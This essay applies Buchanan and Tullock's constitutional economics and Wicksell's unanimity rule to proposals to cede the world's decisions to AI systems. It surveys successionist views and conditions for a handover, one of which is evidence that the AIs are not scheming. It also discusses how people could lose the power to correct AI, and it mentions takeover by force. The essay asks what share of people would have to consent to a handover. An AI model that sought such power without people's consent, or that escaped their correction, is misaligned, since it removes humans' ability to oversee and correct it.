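# Constitutional-stage unanimity and ordinary majority rule applied to ceding the world to AI

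## Choosing rules, choosing under rules, and the proposal to hand the world to AI

Constitutional economics is the study of how people choose the rules they live under. Most economics takes those rules as given and studies what people do within them. The Fraser Institute's *Constitutional Economics*, an introduction to the work of the American economist James Buchanan, illustrates the difference with basketball. The National Basketball Association was choosing rules in 1979 when it began to award three points instead of two for shots from behind a new line on the court. A player who afterwards attempts a long shot he would once have passed up is choosing under the rules, and so is a player who fouls on purpose because the penalty seems worth it.

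In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) Buchanan and his colleague Gordon Tullock built a theory of politics on this distinction. They drew on the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who had argued that a tax should need nearly everyone's consent. They held that everyone should agree to the rules of collective life, and that many decisions under those rules can then go to a majority.

Several writers now argue for a handover, meaning a deliberate and peaceful transfer to AI systems of the power to make the most important collective decisions. In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, the number of people who must agree depends on the kind of choice they are making. The theory seems to require everyone's agreement if a handover changes the rules, but a majority might be enough if it is an ordinary policy chosen under existing rules. Possibly, neither kind of vote can authorise a handover.

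### The two stages

At the constitutional stage, people choose the rules by which they will make later collective decisions. At the ordinary stage, which Buchanan called "post-constitutional", they repeatedly choose policies under rules already agreed. For example, a legislature acts at the ordinary stage when it votes on this year's budget, but the rule that a budget needs a majority belongs to the constitutional stage. A decision's stage depends on its function, not on the document that records it. A statute that settles who may vote is therefore a constitutional choice in this sense, while a clause in a national constitution about the colours of the flag hardly is.

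People can return to the constitutional stage after the founding, as the basketball league did, whenever they propose to change a rule. As Buchanan often said, "We start from here." They compare the new rule with the status quo, the arrangement that stays in force if no proposal passes.

Under a unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if every member agrees, so each person has a veto. A qualified majority is any required share of votes above one half and below all. The Fraser Institute points out that a group requiring 90 per cent approval can still act against the interests of a tenth of its members; one requiring two thirds can act against a third. Unanimity prevents this, but it is very slow, and a country that needed every citizen's approval for every road would build few roads. Buchanan and Tullock weighed the risk of being outvoted against the difficulty of reaching agreement to explain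 when people would settle for a majority.

The link between the two stages matters a good deal for a handover, because a majority's decision can rest indirectly on unanimous consent. Suppose everyone agrees, at the constitutional stage, that a majority may set taxes. A taxpayer who later loses a vote has still agreed to the procedure and to the risk of losing. Without that earlier agreement, the only support for the decision is that more people voted for it. Buchanan knew that actual governments often fall short of this standard, and he used it as a benchmark for judging rules.

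### What people would be handing over

A handover to AI can involve decisions or trust. People hand over decisions when AI systems in effect choose and people at most sign off. A president who approves every recommendation of an AI adviser because he can no longer find fault with its reasoning has handed over decisions, even though he signs each order. People hand over trust when they let AI systems become so capable and so well placed that nobody could stop or correct them if they turned against people.

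Handing over decisions and handing over trust can happen separately. A city might let an AI system write its bus timetables and its budget but keep the power to switch the system off the same afternoon, which would hand over decisions but very little trust. A state might put AI systems in charge of its weapons and computer networks, under orders to obey elected officials. The officials would still decide everything, but they would have no defence if the systems stopped obeying.

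A later majority can take back a decision handed to AI systems, but once people can no longer correct those systems, it can take back trust only if the systems cooperate. AI systems with good values might choose to return power to people. Under the two-stage theory, a choice that binds all later choices looks more like a choice of rules than like a budget. The line is blurry in practice, since a society that runs its economy on AI could lose the ability to correct it without anyone having decided to give that ability up.

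*Against Against Handover*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes several such scenarios. In the mildest, AI systems have replaced human soldiers and are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any president or general. People still elect leaders and pass laws, but their government ultimately depends on the military AIs' values, so they have handed over trust. In a stronger scenario, they also hand over decisions. A constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president, and American voters in 2028 choose between four human politicians and a "perfectly-aligned" AI, meaning one whose goals really are those people wanted it to have. In another, each citizen has an AI representative, trained on their political preferences, that bargains and votes for them but can be overridden by them.

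The presidential scenario also shows why it is hard to assign a handover to one stage. The amendment changes a rule, and the election that follows is an ordinary choice under the amended rule. Someone who objects to being governed by an AI could lose at either step, and the two steps need different majorities.

### Who wants a handover

A successionist thinks it would be good for AI to take over from humanity in deciding the future. A critical essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, applies the label to ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The Vox podcast The Gray Area introduced successionism as a growing movement in an interview with the journalist Sigal Samuel, but the movement's size is hard to judge. Jasmine Sun, a writer who has spent time among Silicon Valley's AI developers, found a range of motives there. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's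 summary of her reporting, only a few people hope for a world run by machines.

The phrase "worthy successor" comes from an essay by Daniel Faggella of Emerj AI Research, which calls such a successor the purpose of artificial general intelligence. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, an episode of his podcast The Trajectory, he describes his subject as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Not every replacement would qualify, and his interview with Wright (2026), *AI After Us*, included succession scenarios to avoid. However, Faggella's phrase concerns merit rather than permission, and an intelligence might deserve to steer the future but lack the agreement of the people it would be steering.

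Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues mainly that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave the argument in four steps to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. First, there is no consensus about how the world should be run, and no organisation could impose one. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

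Sutton has presented this view to several audiences. According to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that granting autonomy to advanced AI might one day be desirable and even necessary. In *The future of AI*, a lecture in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) urged listeners to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

If succession will come whatever people decide, there is little point in asking what share of them must approve it. But Sutton also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and he called this very important. That would be hard to achieve, because the first step of his own argument is that people do not agree about how the world should be run, and people who disagree about that are unlikely all to volunteer for the same successor. He would probably not want a world vote anyway, since according to the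 Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), a report on one of his talks, he proposed "decentralized cooperation" as a sturdier alternative to a common purpose.

Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* uses evolutionary theory to argue for a similar welcome. It argues that advanced AIs inherit human culture, which makes them our descendants in the technical Darwinian sense, and that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants even when they are different. This may explain why some people would agree to a handover, but it doesn't give them the authority to agree on anyone else's behalf.

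Some supporters of a handover reject the successionist label. Astral Codex Ten uses "true successionism" for the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or trample on their interests, and condemns it. It uses "handoverism" for the view that humans should put their own interests first, and that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests well. A takeover by force is not a handover, so voting rules do not apply to it.

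### Adelstein's conditions

The most detailed proposal is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* by Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026). He expects AIs to become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to make decisions that humans would be too slow to make. He wants power to go to AIs that reason about morality and change their values in response to good arguments. He is very worried that AIs might instead lock in the moral beliefs of people alive in this century, and also worries about AIs that care only about profit.

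He sees several ways this could happen. AIs might gradually take on more decisions until they make nearly all the important ones, much as each new generation comes to run a society without anyone choosing to hand it over. Rival groups might agree to let AIs decide, each expecting the AIs to rule in its favour. People might recognise how often they make mistakes and leave the most serious choices to AI. Or governments might grant economic and political rights to digital minds, meaning AI systems with interests of their own, which could become so numerous that they would make almost every decision. The last path is odd under Buchanan and Tullock's theory, because people would vote on who counts as a voter, never on the handover itself, and the new majority would then make the decisions.

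A slow process like this might leave no obvious moment to check anything. Bentham's Bulldog raises the problem himself and guesses that separate decisions would still come up, such as whether to give AIs control over the legal system. If he is right, people could vote on those decisions.

Before people hand off most critical decisions, he wants AIs to meet six conditions:

- *Alignment.* There is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. It could come from friendly behaviour on important occasions when they could have misbehaved, or from interpretability research, which tries to read a system's motives from its inner workings.
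- *Philosophical aptitude.* The AIs want to find moral truths and are good at looking for them. Surveys of professional philosophers could help to establish this, and so could purpose-built tests.
- *No lock-in.* They are willing to revise their values in the light of new evidence.
- *Coherence.* Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he thinks is not true of current AIs.
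- *Intelligence.* They are clever enough for the decisions in question. For most decisions to pass to them, they would need immense superiority over people.
- *Testing.* They have done well at lower stakes, for instance in running a company. A period should follow in which people still make the high-stakes decisions, mostly in consultation with AI.

These conditions are demanding, and all of them apply to the AIs. None sets the share of people who must agree or requires that people be able to take the power back, since the rule against lock-in protects only the openness of the AIs' values. Somebody would also have to certify that the AIs had met the conditions, and the list does not specify who. To guard against power grabs, Bentham's Bulldog suggests handing power to several different AIs on condition that they reach some consensus. This is a kind of consent rule, but it requires consent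 from the AIs rather than from people. He answers the objection that a handover would disenfranchise people partly by doubting that democratic participation has value apart from the decisions it produces.

### How many people would have to agree

If some AI met all six conditions, how many people would have to agree to hand it the world? Suppose, for simplicity, that the world has eight billion people and all of them vote. A simple majority could approve the handover over the objections of almost four billion people. A two-thirds requirement could still leave about 2.7 billion unwilling subjects, and a 90 per cent requirement 800 million. Under a unanimity rule, a single refusal would keep the status quo.

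Which of these numbers applies depends on what kind of decision a handover is. Buchanan's test for a desirable rule is whether everyone it will govern could agree to it. If AI systems are to govern the world, "everyone" means the world's population, and only a small fraction of those people can vote in an American presidential election. If a handover is an ordinary policy, a majority may be enough, but only where everyone has already accepted a rule that lets majorities decide matters of this kind. No such rule exists for the world as a whole. If a handover would end people's power to make rules at all, one can reasonably doubt that either stage could authorise it, however large the vote.

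Nobody appears to have applied Buchanan and Tullock's theory to a handover, although only a thorough search could establish that. The nearest use of it in writing on AI is Ghoroghi (2026), *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, which borrows the distinction between choosing rules and choosing within them to govern the AI agents that increasingly manage heating, energy and transport. Higher rules, harder to amend than the rest, would bind every agent whoever built it, and an independent check would block any command that broke them. That constitution would constrain the AIs, whereas a handover would put them in charge. Conclusions about a handover therefore extend the theory to a case that Buchanan and Tullock did not discuss, and one can reject an extension without rejecting the theory.

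Ghoroghi also separates three meanings of the word "constitutional", all of which appear in arguments about a handover. For lawyers, it refers to a state's basic law. The amendment that would let an AI run for president is constitutional in this sense, and the United States could adopt it without unanimity, with two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states. For Buchanan and Tullock, the word refers to any choice of the rules for later choices. AI companies use it for written principles that shape how an AI is disposed to behave. In Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers against such principles. Bentham's Bulldog means documents of this kind when he recommends that "model constitutions" express a commitment to the true moral theory, if there is one. A company can write and rewrite a model constitution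 without asking the people whom the AI may someday govern, so even an excellent one does not provide any of the agreement that the constitutional stage requires.

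## Wicksell's rule that a tax needs nearly everyone's consent

Buchanan and Tullock took their idea of consent from *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1896), an essay by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell (1851–1926). In it, Wicksell asked when a parliament may justly make people pay for something.

Wicksell started from an old principle, that public services should be worth at least as much to each taxpayer as he pays for them. He claimed no originality for it, as Thomas (2023) notes in *Knut Wicksell*, but he added a method for applying it. An official cannot tell how much a new road is worth to a farmer or a shopkeeper, but a parliament can find out whether their representatives will accept the road at a given price. If they won't, Wicksell thought it wrong to charge them anyway. He called it "a blatant injustice" to make someone contribute to an activity that does nothing for him or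 even works against his interests (quoted in DBx, 2017, *Quotation of the Day*).

### Voting on the spending and the tax together

Under Wicksell's procedure, anyone who proposes a new expense must also propose the taxes to cover it, and parliament votes on both at once. If the package fails, members can try a different division of the cost. A package passes only with relative unanimity, meaning a very large qualified majority, so a fairly small minority can block it. Once it passes, the state can still compel people to pay. *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) points out that their consent was to the decision, not to the payment.

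Wicksell regarded it as indispensable that parliament vote on each expense together with its tax. When a parliament approves spending first, it then has to find the money somehow, and a simple majority seems to be the only way to settle who pays. Voting on both together lets members choose among many possible packages, and he thought they would then recognise that a package acceptable to everyone is fairer than one that suits whichever majority happens to exist. The change would not need a constitutional amendment, since parties could already make their approval of an expense depend on how parliament would pay for it.

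Suppose Anna, Björn and Carin are considering a footbridge that costs 90 kronor. It is worth 60 to Anna, 40 to Björn and 10 to Carin, who seldom crosses the river. Its total value, 110, is more than its cost. But if each pays 30, Carin loses 20, so she votes no. They then try taxes that better match what the bridge is worth to each person.

| | Value of the bridge | Equal tax | Gain or loss | Adjusted tax | Gain |
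|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 30 | +30 | 48 | +12 |
| Björn | 40 | 30 | +10 | 34 | +6 |
| Carin | 10 | 30 | −20 | 8 | +2 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | +20 | 90 | +20 |

Now all three gain, and the bridge passes unanimously. Other ways of splitting the cost would work too, as long as nobody pays more than the bridge is worth to them.

Now suppose that the bridge still costs 90 but is worth only 40 to Anna, 35 to Björn and 5 to Carin. With equal taxes of 30 each, Anna gains 10 and Björn gains 5, so a majority would build it, while Carin loses 25. Under a unanimity rule, the bridge would fail however the tax was divided. The three would together pay at most 80, so any division that covers the cost charges at least one of them more than the bridge is worth to them, and that person will vote no. In general, if *v*ᵢ is the most that person *i* would pay and *C* is the cost, a division that leaves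 nobody worse off exists exactly when *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ ≥ *C*.

In the English translation that Thomas quotes, Wicksell concluded from this that failure to find an acceptable division is the "sole possible" proof that a public activity is not worth its cost. That seems too strong, because people can hide what they would pay. Carin might claim that the first bridge is worth nothing to her, hoping to cross it for free.

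Wicksell expected the state to take on more activities under this rule, not fewer, because people would stop fighting useful proposals once they knew that nobody could impose the cost on them. He also expected taxpayers to stop seeing taxes as a burden.

### How large a majority

Later writers disagree about the fractions Wicksell had in mind. Wagner, in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, treats three quarters and seven eighths as illustrations. The political scientist Zdravko Petak (1998), in *Javne financije i teorija javnog izbora*, gives a range of 75 to 90 per cent. Filoso lists three quarters, five eighths and seven eighths. Five eighths is hard to believe, since it would let a parliament overrule three members in every eight. It may be a slip for five sixths, which would fit Petak's range. Wicksell gives no fraction when he returns to the subject in the essay's last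 two chapters. Between three quarters and nine tenths is a reasonable reading, but his argument doesn't depend on an exact figure.

Wicksell meant the rule for a parliament, not for a vote of the whole population. Wagner explains that Wicksell assumed proportional representation could produce a parliament resembling the population in miniature, so that near-unanimity among its members would mean near-unanimity among the people. This assumption becomes less plausible as the population grows. In a world parliament of 800 seats, each member would represent ten million people, and an objection shared by fewer people than that might have no member to voice it.

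Votes among governments are even further from what Wicksell had in mind. EconPol, a European research network, uses his argument to support the unanimity requirement for European Union tax policy, which gives each member state a veto. Every government could consent to a treaty ceding the world to AI while billions of their citizens opposed it.

### What the rule takes for granted

A veto protects what people already have, so, as Wicksell stated, the results are only as just as the distribution they start from. In his view, someone whom the state forces to return property he held unlawfully has not paid for anything or made a sacrifice that counts. When the public no longer considered some kinds of property or income just, he thought society had a right and a duty to correct them. He thought it would be asking too much to make the correction depend on the consent of the people with most to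 lose.

Wicksell still would not let a bare majority correct property rights. He wanted the support of an overwhelming majority, as close to unanimity as possible. He required this to keep society stable, and did not think the owners had a right to the protection. He also wanted corrections to apply mainly to future gains and to follow a general rule, so that parliament could not take one fortune after another as it needed money.

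Wicksell's main example was land in growing towns. The assessed value of taxable property in Stockholm rose from 177 million kronor in 1875 to 469 million in 1890, and he thought landowners had done little to earn their part of the increase. He wanted the state to announce that it would claim most such increases in future. He treated inheritance similarly. Thomas says he proposed confiscatory inheritance taxes, but in the essay he calls the idea that such taxes could cure inequality an illusion, and he prefers a limit on how much any one person may receive.

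The rule also does not cover commitments the state has already made. If a government owes interest to its lenders, parliament has to find the money, so there is no room for a veto. Wicksell seems to have accepted that a simple majority would decide such cases.

### Buchanan's and Musgrave's readings

Buchanan found Wicksell's book in a Chicago library soon after finishing his doctorate. According to Petak, Buchanan said in his Nobel lecture that he would not have been giving it without the book's influence. In a retrospective on *The Calculus of Consent*, Wagner counts only three citations of Wicksell but still considers him central to the work.

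Richard Musgrave, a German-born American economist who co-edited the first English translation of the essay, took something different from it. Marianne Johnson (2006), in *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule*, writes that scholars generally regard Musgrave's and Buchanan's views of Wicksell as radically different. Both men agreed that his work was original and that economists must study the rules by which societies decide. Filoso traces the split to Wicksell's condition that the starting distribution be just. Musgrave kept this condition by dividing the government's budget into branches, one of which would redistribute income by compulsion so that taxpayers could bargain over public services from a fair position. Buchanan kept the requirement of consent, applying full unanimity to the choice of rules, but no longer required that people start from a just distribution.

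Wicksell had a separate procedure for correcting an unjust distribution, and it did not need the consent of the losers. Filoso therefore overstates the problem in describing Wicksell as stuck because the rich would veto any redistribution that made the starting point just.

Johnson argues that Wicksell mainly wanted to show how to pay for public services once a society had decided how much to leave to the state. If so, people could use his rule to decide how to share the burdens of a handover, but not whether to have one. However, in the passage about "sole possible" proof, Wicksell uses the failure to agree on taxes as a reason to reject the activity itself, which counts against her reading.

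The difference between Buchanan and Musgrave could change the result of a vote on a handover. Suppose that supporters offer every adult in the world a thousand dollars to vote yes. Many very poor people would accept, but probably few rich ones. Buchanan's reading starts from the status quo, so the consent of the poor counts like anyone else's. That consent is suspect on Musgrave's reading, because poor people might have refused the same offer if they had started with a fair share.

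### Why calling it ordinary policy does not help much

Wicksell was writing about a parliament's routine business, which belongs to the ordinary stage in Buchanan and Tullock's theory. Calling a handover to AI ordinary policy might lower the required majority under their theory, but it would help supporters little under Wicksell's. If objections from a quarter of its members are enough to stop a parliament from building a bridge, they should also be enough to stop it from giving away its most important decisions. Supporters who want to rely on a simple majority therefore need the prior unanimous agreement that Buchanan and Tullock added.

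Applying Wicksell's rule to a handover goes beyond anything he wrote, because the rule is about money and a handover changes who makes decisions. The closest parallel in his essay is probably the correction of property rights, which also changes what people are entitled to. He wanted an overwhelming majority for that too.

The exception for existing commitments is a more serious loophole. A government could sign a thirty-year contract that puts AI systems in charge of its courts and power grid, and only afterwards ask parliament for the money. Parliament would then be paying a debt, so a simple majority could approve the spending. Several such contracts could bring about most of a handover without a vote under Wicksell's rule. To prevent this, parliament would have to vote on each contract under that rule before the government signed it.

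Successionists might also appeal to the condition that the starting point be just. They could argue that humanity holds its control of the future unjustly, perhaps because people use it to harm animals or would use it to exclude digital minds, and that nobody needs the consent of unjust holders. Wicksell took a similar view of some property, but he would still have wanted an overwhelming majority to approve the correction. If only people vote, that majority would consist of the people whose control is in dispute.

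### What a package would contain

On Wicksell's approach, supporters who lose a vote on a handover should change the terms and try again. Each proposal would have to state which decisions pass to AI systems and what people receive in exchange, and people would vote on both together. Handing over now and settling the compensation later would break his rule, just as approving a budget before deciding who pays for it would.

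Some of the compensation would be money, for instance for people who would lose their work or their office. Wicksell's treatment of land suggests a source for this money. If AI systems made the world much richer, most owners of the new wealth would have done little to produce it, and the public could claim a large share. Wicksell advised making such claims early, before anyone counted on the gains.

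Money would not satisfy someone who fears that the AI systems will turn against people. She would want safeguards, such as a trial period, a working off switch, a list of decisions that stay with humans, or a region left out of the arrangement. These terms reduce the risk to her, but they also hand over less. A package with enough safeguards to win over nearly everyone might give the AI systems many decisions to make while requiring people to place almost no trust in them.

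Supporters of ceding the world to AI would also have to compensate careful voters in advance. A taxpayer whom the state cheats can go to court or vote against the government, but after the handover people could not enforce any payment still due to them. A careful voter would therefore trust a promise of later payment little more than she trusted the AI systems' goodwill.

Some people would refuse every package. Suppose Anna and Björn would each gain a million kronor from a handover, while Carin believes that people ought to govern themselves and would not sell her consent for any sum. Under full unanimity the proposal fails, and by Wicksell's reasoning its failure proves that the handover was not worthwhile. A critic could answer that Carin's refusal shows only that she would not accept money. But Wicksell had no other measure of worth. In a sentence Johnson quotes, he made the taxpayer's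 own opinion the test of whether a benefit is as great as its price. Someone who accepts that test cannot dismiss Carin's valuation as unreasonable.

Relative unanimity would stop a lone objector from blocking the handover, though a quarter of the voters could still do so. Those who are outvoted may still lose something, as does a pacifist who has to pay for an army. By Wicksell's own standard, the state wrongs the pacifist. Wagner describes the move away from full unanimity as a compromise with expediency, made because complete agreement would be too hard to reach. The pacifist can at least hope to win a later vote and cut the army's budget. After the handover, people might never get another vote, so there is less excuse for the compromise, and a follower of Wicksell should probably ask for a majority closer to nine tenths than to three quarters.

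## Buchanan and Tullock's account of when majorities may decide

Wicksell accepted less than full unanimity because complete agreement is hard to reach, but he left the exact majority open. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock offer a method for choosing it. They imagine one person at the constitutional stage who must pick a voting rule for some activity, such as road repair, before she knows which proposals will come up. She weighs external costs, which are the losses she expects from collective decisions taken against her will, against decision costs, which are the time, bargaining and lost opportunities that reaching agreement requires. A rule that demands more agreement lowers her external costs but raises her decision costs, so she looks for the rule that minimizes their sum.

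In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, a person may be selfish or generous. The theory assumes only that people want different things and that some of their disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts.

### The external-cost curve

Chapter 6 of the book, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, starts with the loosest possible rule, under which any one member can commit the whole group. Suppose that any resident of a town can order repairs to his own street, and the town spreads the bill over all property owners. Each resident gets most of the benefit of his repairs and pays a small share of the cost, so everyone orders too many. A resident choosing among rules would expect heavy losses under this one. She would expect smaller losses if a single road commissioner made all the decisions, even one she could not control, because only one person would then be spending her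 money.

The more people who must agree before the town acts, the fewer harmful decisions get through. Buchanan and Tullock write this as *C*ᵢ = *f*(*N*ₐ), where *C*ᵢ is the present value of the losses that person *i* expects from other people's actions and *N*ₐ is the number, out of *N* members, who must agree. The curve slopes downwards and reaches zero only when *N*ₐ equals *N*, because under any weaker rule a decision that harms person *i* could pass without her agreement.

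The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, gives the example of several owners who drill into one pool of oil. Each drains oil that the others could have had, so an owner with modern equipment may well want the group to limit drilling. He can still lose when a majority sets the quotas, because a different quota would have suited him better. Buchanan and Tullock classed his loss with the damage a factory's smoke does to its neighbours, because other people cause it and he can neither prevent it nor claim compensation. They thought economists had written at length about such losses when private firms cause them, but had said almost nothing about the losses that voters impose on each other.

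A decision can pass under a unanimity rule even if it does not directly benefit everyone, because people can pay each other, as with Wicksell's bridge. For example, the town could tax the residents who want cleaner air and pay the factory to install a filter.

### The decision-cost curve

If external costs were all that mattered, everyone would want unanimity for every decision. Buchanan and Tullock accept less only because reaching agreement takes time and effort, which rise steeply as the number of people who must agree approaches the whole group.

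When a proposal needs only half the members, its supporters can replace anyone who asks for too much. Under unanimity they cannot, so each voter has a monopoly on his own consent and can try to get the entire gain from the agreement in exchange for it. Buchanan and Tullock also count the gains lost when people fail to strike good bargains, and suspect that in a large group the total might approach infinity.

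Chapter 8, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, illustrates the difference with a planning rule. In some American towns the owners of a fifth of the nearby properties could block an exception to the zoning plan, so a builder needed the consent of the other four fifths, which is much easier to get than everyone's. An owner who holds out for a large payment risks getting nothing if too few neighbours join his protest. For the same reason, 51 people will agree more easily if they are a majority of a hundred than if they are the whole of a group that needs unanimity, because any of the other 49 can replace someone who holds out.

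Decision costs also rise with the size of the population, since a majority of a hundred citizens is 51 people and a majority of a thousand is 501. Buchanan and Tullock therefore recommend making each decision in the smallest unit that contains most of the people it affects. Small units also limit what a citizen can lose, because someone who can move to the next town never loses much more than the cost of moving. Handing the whole world to AI would need the agreement of a share of eight billion people, and those who disliked the result would have nowhere to go. A city that gave an AI system control of its budget would have far fewer people to persuade, and unhappy residents could leave.

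Differences between people raise both curves. Members of a divided society bargain harder because they know less about each other, and they have more to fear from being outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that such a society should decide fewer things collectively, and they expect Sweden could run more activities jointly than India, Switzerland or the United States. The world's population is more varied than any country's, so by this reasoning it should decide very little as one group.

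### The benevolent dictator

Decision costs alone would favour a dictator, since one person can decide without bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock discuss an argument that resembles the modern case for a handover to AI. They think it might be rational to give all power to a single decision-maker if the common good were easy to identify and everyone wanted to promote it. The argument would be stronger if something could ensure that he stayed benevolent.

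Buchanan and Tullock reject rule by a benevolent dictator because people's interests differ. They argue that someone who thinks a dictator's decisions might harm her will never rationally let him make important ones. Bentham's Bulldog's six conditions can be read as an attempt to guarantee that AI systems in the dictator's place would be benevolent. On Buchanan and Tullock's premises, that guarantee would not satisfy a person whose interests conflict with what the AI systems judge to be best overall.

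But "never" is too strong by Buchanan and Tullock's own method. A person who accepts some risk of harm from a majority because majorities save time could also accept some risk from a dictator who saves more. Buchanan and Tullock expect citizens to let a single official decide where to put the traffic lights. The difference must be the size of the possible loss, and showing how it matters requires both curves.

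### Adding the two curves

For each possible voting rule, the person choosing adds the external cost to the decision cost, and the best rule for her is the one with the lowest total. These costs vary by activity, so the best rule usually does too. Buchanan and Tullock think this is why it is rational to have a constitution, since a group that decided everything by a single rule would hardly need one.

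They drew the curves without numbers, so the following formulas are an illustration and not theirs. Let *q* be the share of people who must agree, and let *L* measure how much a person could lose from collective decisions if no one else's agreement were needed. Suppose that her external cost is *L*(1 − *q*), which falls steadily to zero at unanimity, and that her decision cost is 1/(1.01 − *q*), which is about 1 when hardly anyone has to agree, 2 at 51 per cent, 9 at 90 per cent and 100 at unanimity. Her total cost is

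*T*(*q*) = *L*(1 − *q*) + 1/(1.01 − *q*).

As *q* rises, the first part falls at the rate *L* and the second rises at the rate 1/(1.01 − *q*)². The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

*q* = 1.01 − √(1/*L*).

| Possible loss *L* | Best share | External cost | Decision cost | Total cost | Total cost under a 51 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 1.96 | 2 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
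| 100 | 91% | 9 | 10 | 19 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 4,902 |

A bare majority is best when little is at stake. When the possible loss, *L*, is 25 times larger, the best required majority is 91 per cent, and when *L* is 10,000, the person wants everyone to agree. Under a 51 per cent rule, her total cost would be almost three times the minimum when *L* is 100 and about 49 times when *L* is 10,000.

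She must also compare the total with the cost of taking no collective action. Suppose that *L* is 100 and that the status quo costs her 30, perhaps because smoke from her neighbours' chimneys dirties her washing. She would then accept a collective decision under any rule that required between about 74 and 97 per cent of the vote. Below that range, the harm she expects from other voters' decisions pushes the total above 30, and above it the cost of bargaining does. If the status quo cost her less than 19, she would prefer to leave it alone, because a collective decision under any voting rule would cost her more.

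At *L* = 10,000 the lowest total is 100. A person whose status quo costs less than 100 would reject collective decision, even under a unanimity rule that gave her a veto. Many people seem likely to view a handover this way. Someone who finds government by humans tolerable, and thinks she could lose everything in a bad handover, may want it kept off the agenda rather than decided by a better voting rule. A person who expects humans to destroy themselves without AI rule has a much costlier status quo and would be more willing to start bargaining.

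### How much depends on the shape of the curves

The result for *L* = 10,000 depends on the cost of complete agreement being high but finite. If the decision cost were 1/(1 − *q*), it would grow without limit as the share approached 100 per cent. The best share would then be 99 per cent, and the lowest total would double to 200. Among eight billion people, a 99 per cent rule would let the majority override as many as 80 million. Buchanan and Tullock's remark about costs approaching infinity suggests that the second formula may be closer to their view for very large groups.

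Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, objects that the combined curve need not have a lowest point in the middle. External costs might stay high until nearly everyone has to agree, and decision costs might rise quickly at first and then level off, because people are easier to persuade once many others have agreed. The lowest point would then be at one end or the other. Nguyen reads this as a choice between unanimity and leaving the matter to private action. The left end of Buchanan and Tullock's diagram is actually the rule that lets any one person act for everyone, which they consider worse than private action. But someone who rejected that rule would still have to choose between unanimity and no collective decision.

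For a handover, the assumption about external costs is plausible, but the one about decision costs is harder to accept. Up to a point, people may well agree because many others have, but the last few to refuse are likely to be those with the deepest objections or the strongest incentive to hold out.

The number of votes matters too. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, simulated a single yes-or-no vote among a hundred people, of whom 35 tended to lose from the proposal, 35 to gain and 30 were about evenly placed. If the rule required fewer than about 45 votes, the proposal nearly always passed and imposed losses. If it required more than about 60, the proposal nearly always failed, so a person was about as safe from those losses under a 60 per cent rule as under unanimity. Decision costs did not favour any rule, because nobody could renegotiate the proposal and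 voting took the same effort under every rule.

A 60 per cent rule was safe in that simulation only because the proposal was too unpopular to pass. If 85 of the hundred people had wanted it, the rule would not have protected the other 15. The result therefore offers little reassurance to a minority opposed to a handover that most people want.

The best share changed when supporters could improve a failed proposal and try again. In simulations by Dougherty and colleagues where each version was much better for everyone than the one before, a typical voter did best when 95 of the hundred had to agree. When the improvements became smaller each time, the best number was 82 for a typical voter and 88 for a member of the group that started out worst off. All three figures are close to the range Wicksell had in mind, but much smaller majorities were best when each round cost ten times as much.

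They also found two cases in which requiring more agreement backfired. In one, each new version of a proposal hurt half the voters more than the last, so a rule that delayed passage led to a harsher version. In the other, one group wrongly believed that proposals would harm it, and rules close to unanimity blocked many changes that would have helped everyone. Supporters of a handover could say that fear of AI is a mistake of this kind. They would need evidence, since voters can also mistakenly approve something that will hurt them.

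### Why 51 per cent is nothing special

Buchanan and Tullock worked through their whole analysis without needing to mention majority rule, which most people think of as the normal way to decide things. Unanimity has a special place because only unanimity reduces external costs to zero. Any other share of required votes is just a point along the cost curves, and 51 per cent did not seem to them "much preferable to 49 per cent".

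In the example, if *L* falls from 4 to 3.7, the best share falls from 51 to 49 per cent, with no abrupt change as it passes one half. One half would matter only if at least one of the curves bent suddenly there, and Buchanan and Tullock thought that anyone who believed this should have to demonstrate it.

The economist Dennis Mueller later proposed a reason for singling out a bare majority, which Dougherty and colleagues describe. If 40 votes out of a hundred were enough, 43 people could vote to repair the streets, and then 45 could vote to cancel the repairs. The group might go back and forth forever, so its decision costs jump when the required share drops to one half or below. A bare majority is therefore the smallest share that avoids contradictory decisions.

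Mueller's argument works only where a minority can undo what another minority has done. It does not fit the United States Supreme Court's choice of cases, for example, because four of the nine judges can accept a case and the other five cannot reverse that decision. The argument is still a good reason not to set the threshold below one half on most questions. But it is no reason to stop at 51 per cent when much is at stake, and it would not apply to a handover that nobody could undo. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor instead defended majority rule by arguing that it gives a person the best chance of getting the outcome she votes for.

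### Two kinds of activity

Buchanan and Tullock divide collective activity into two broad categories. The first contains decisions that change basic human or property rights after the community has defined and accepted those rights. The second contains the routine services that governments usually provide.

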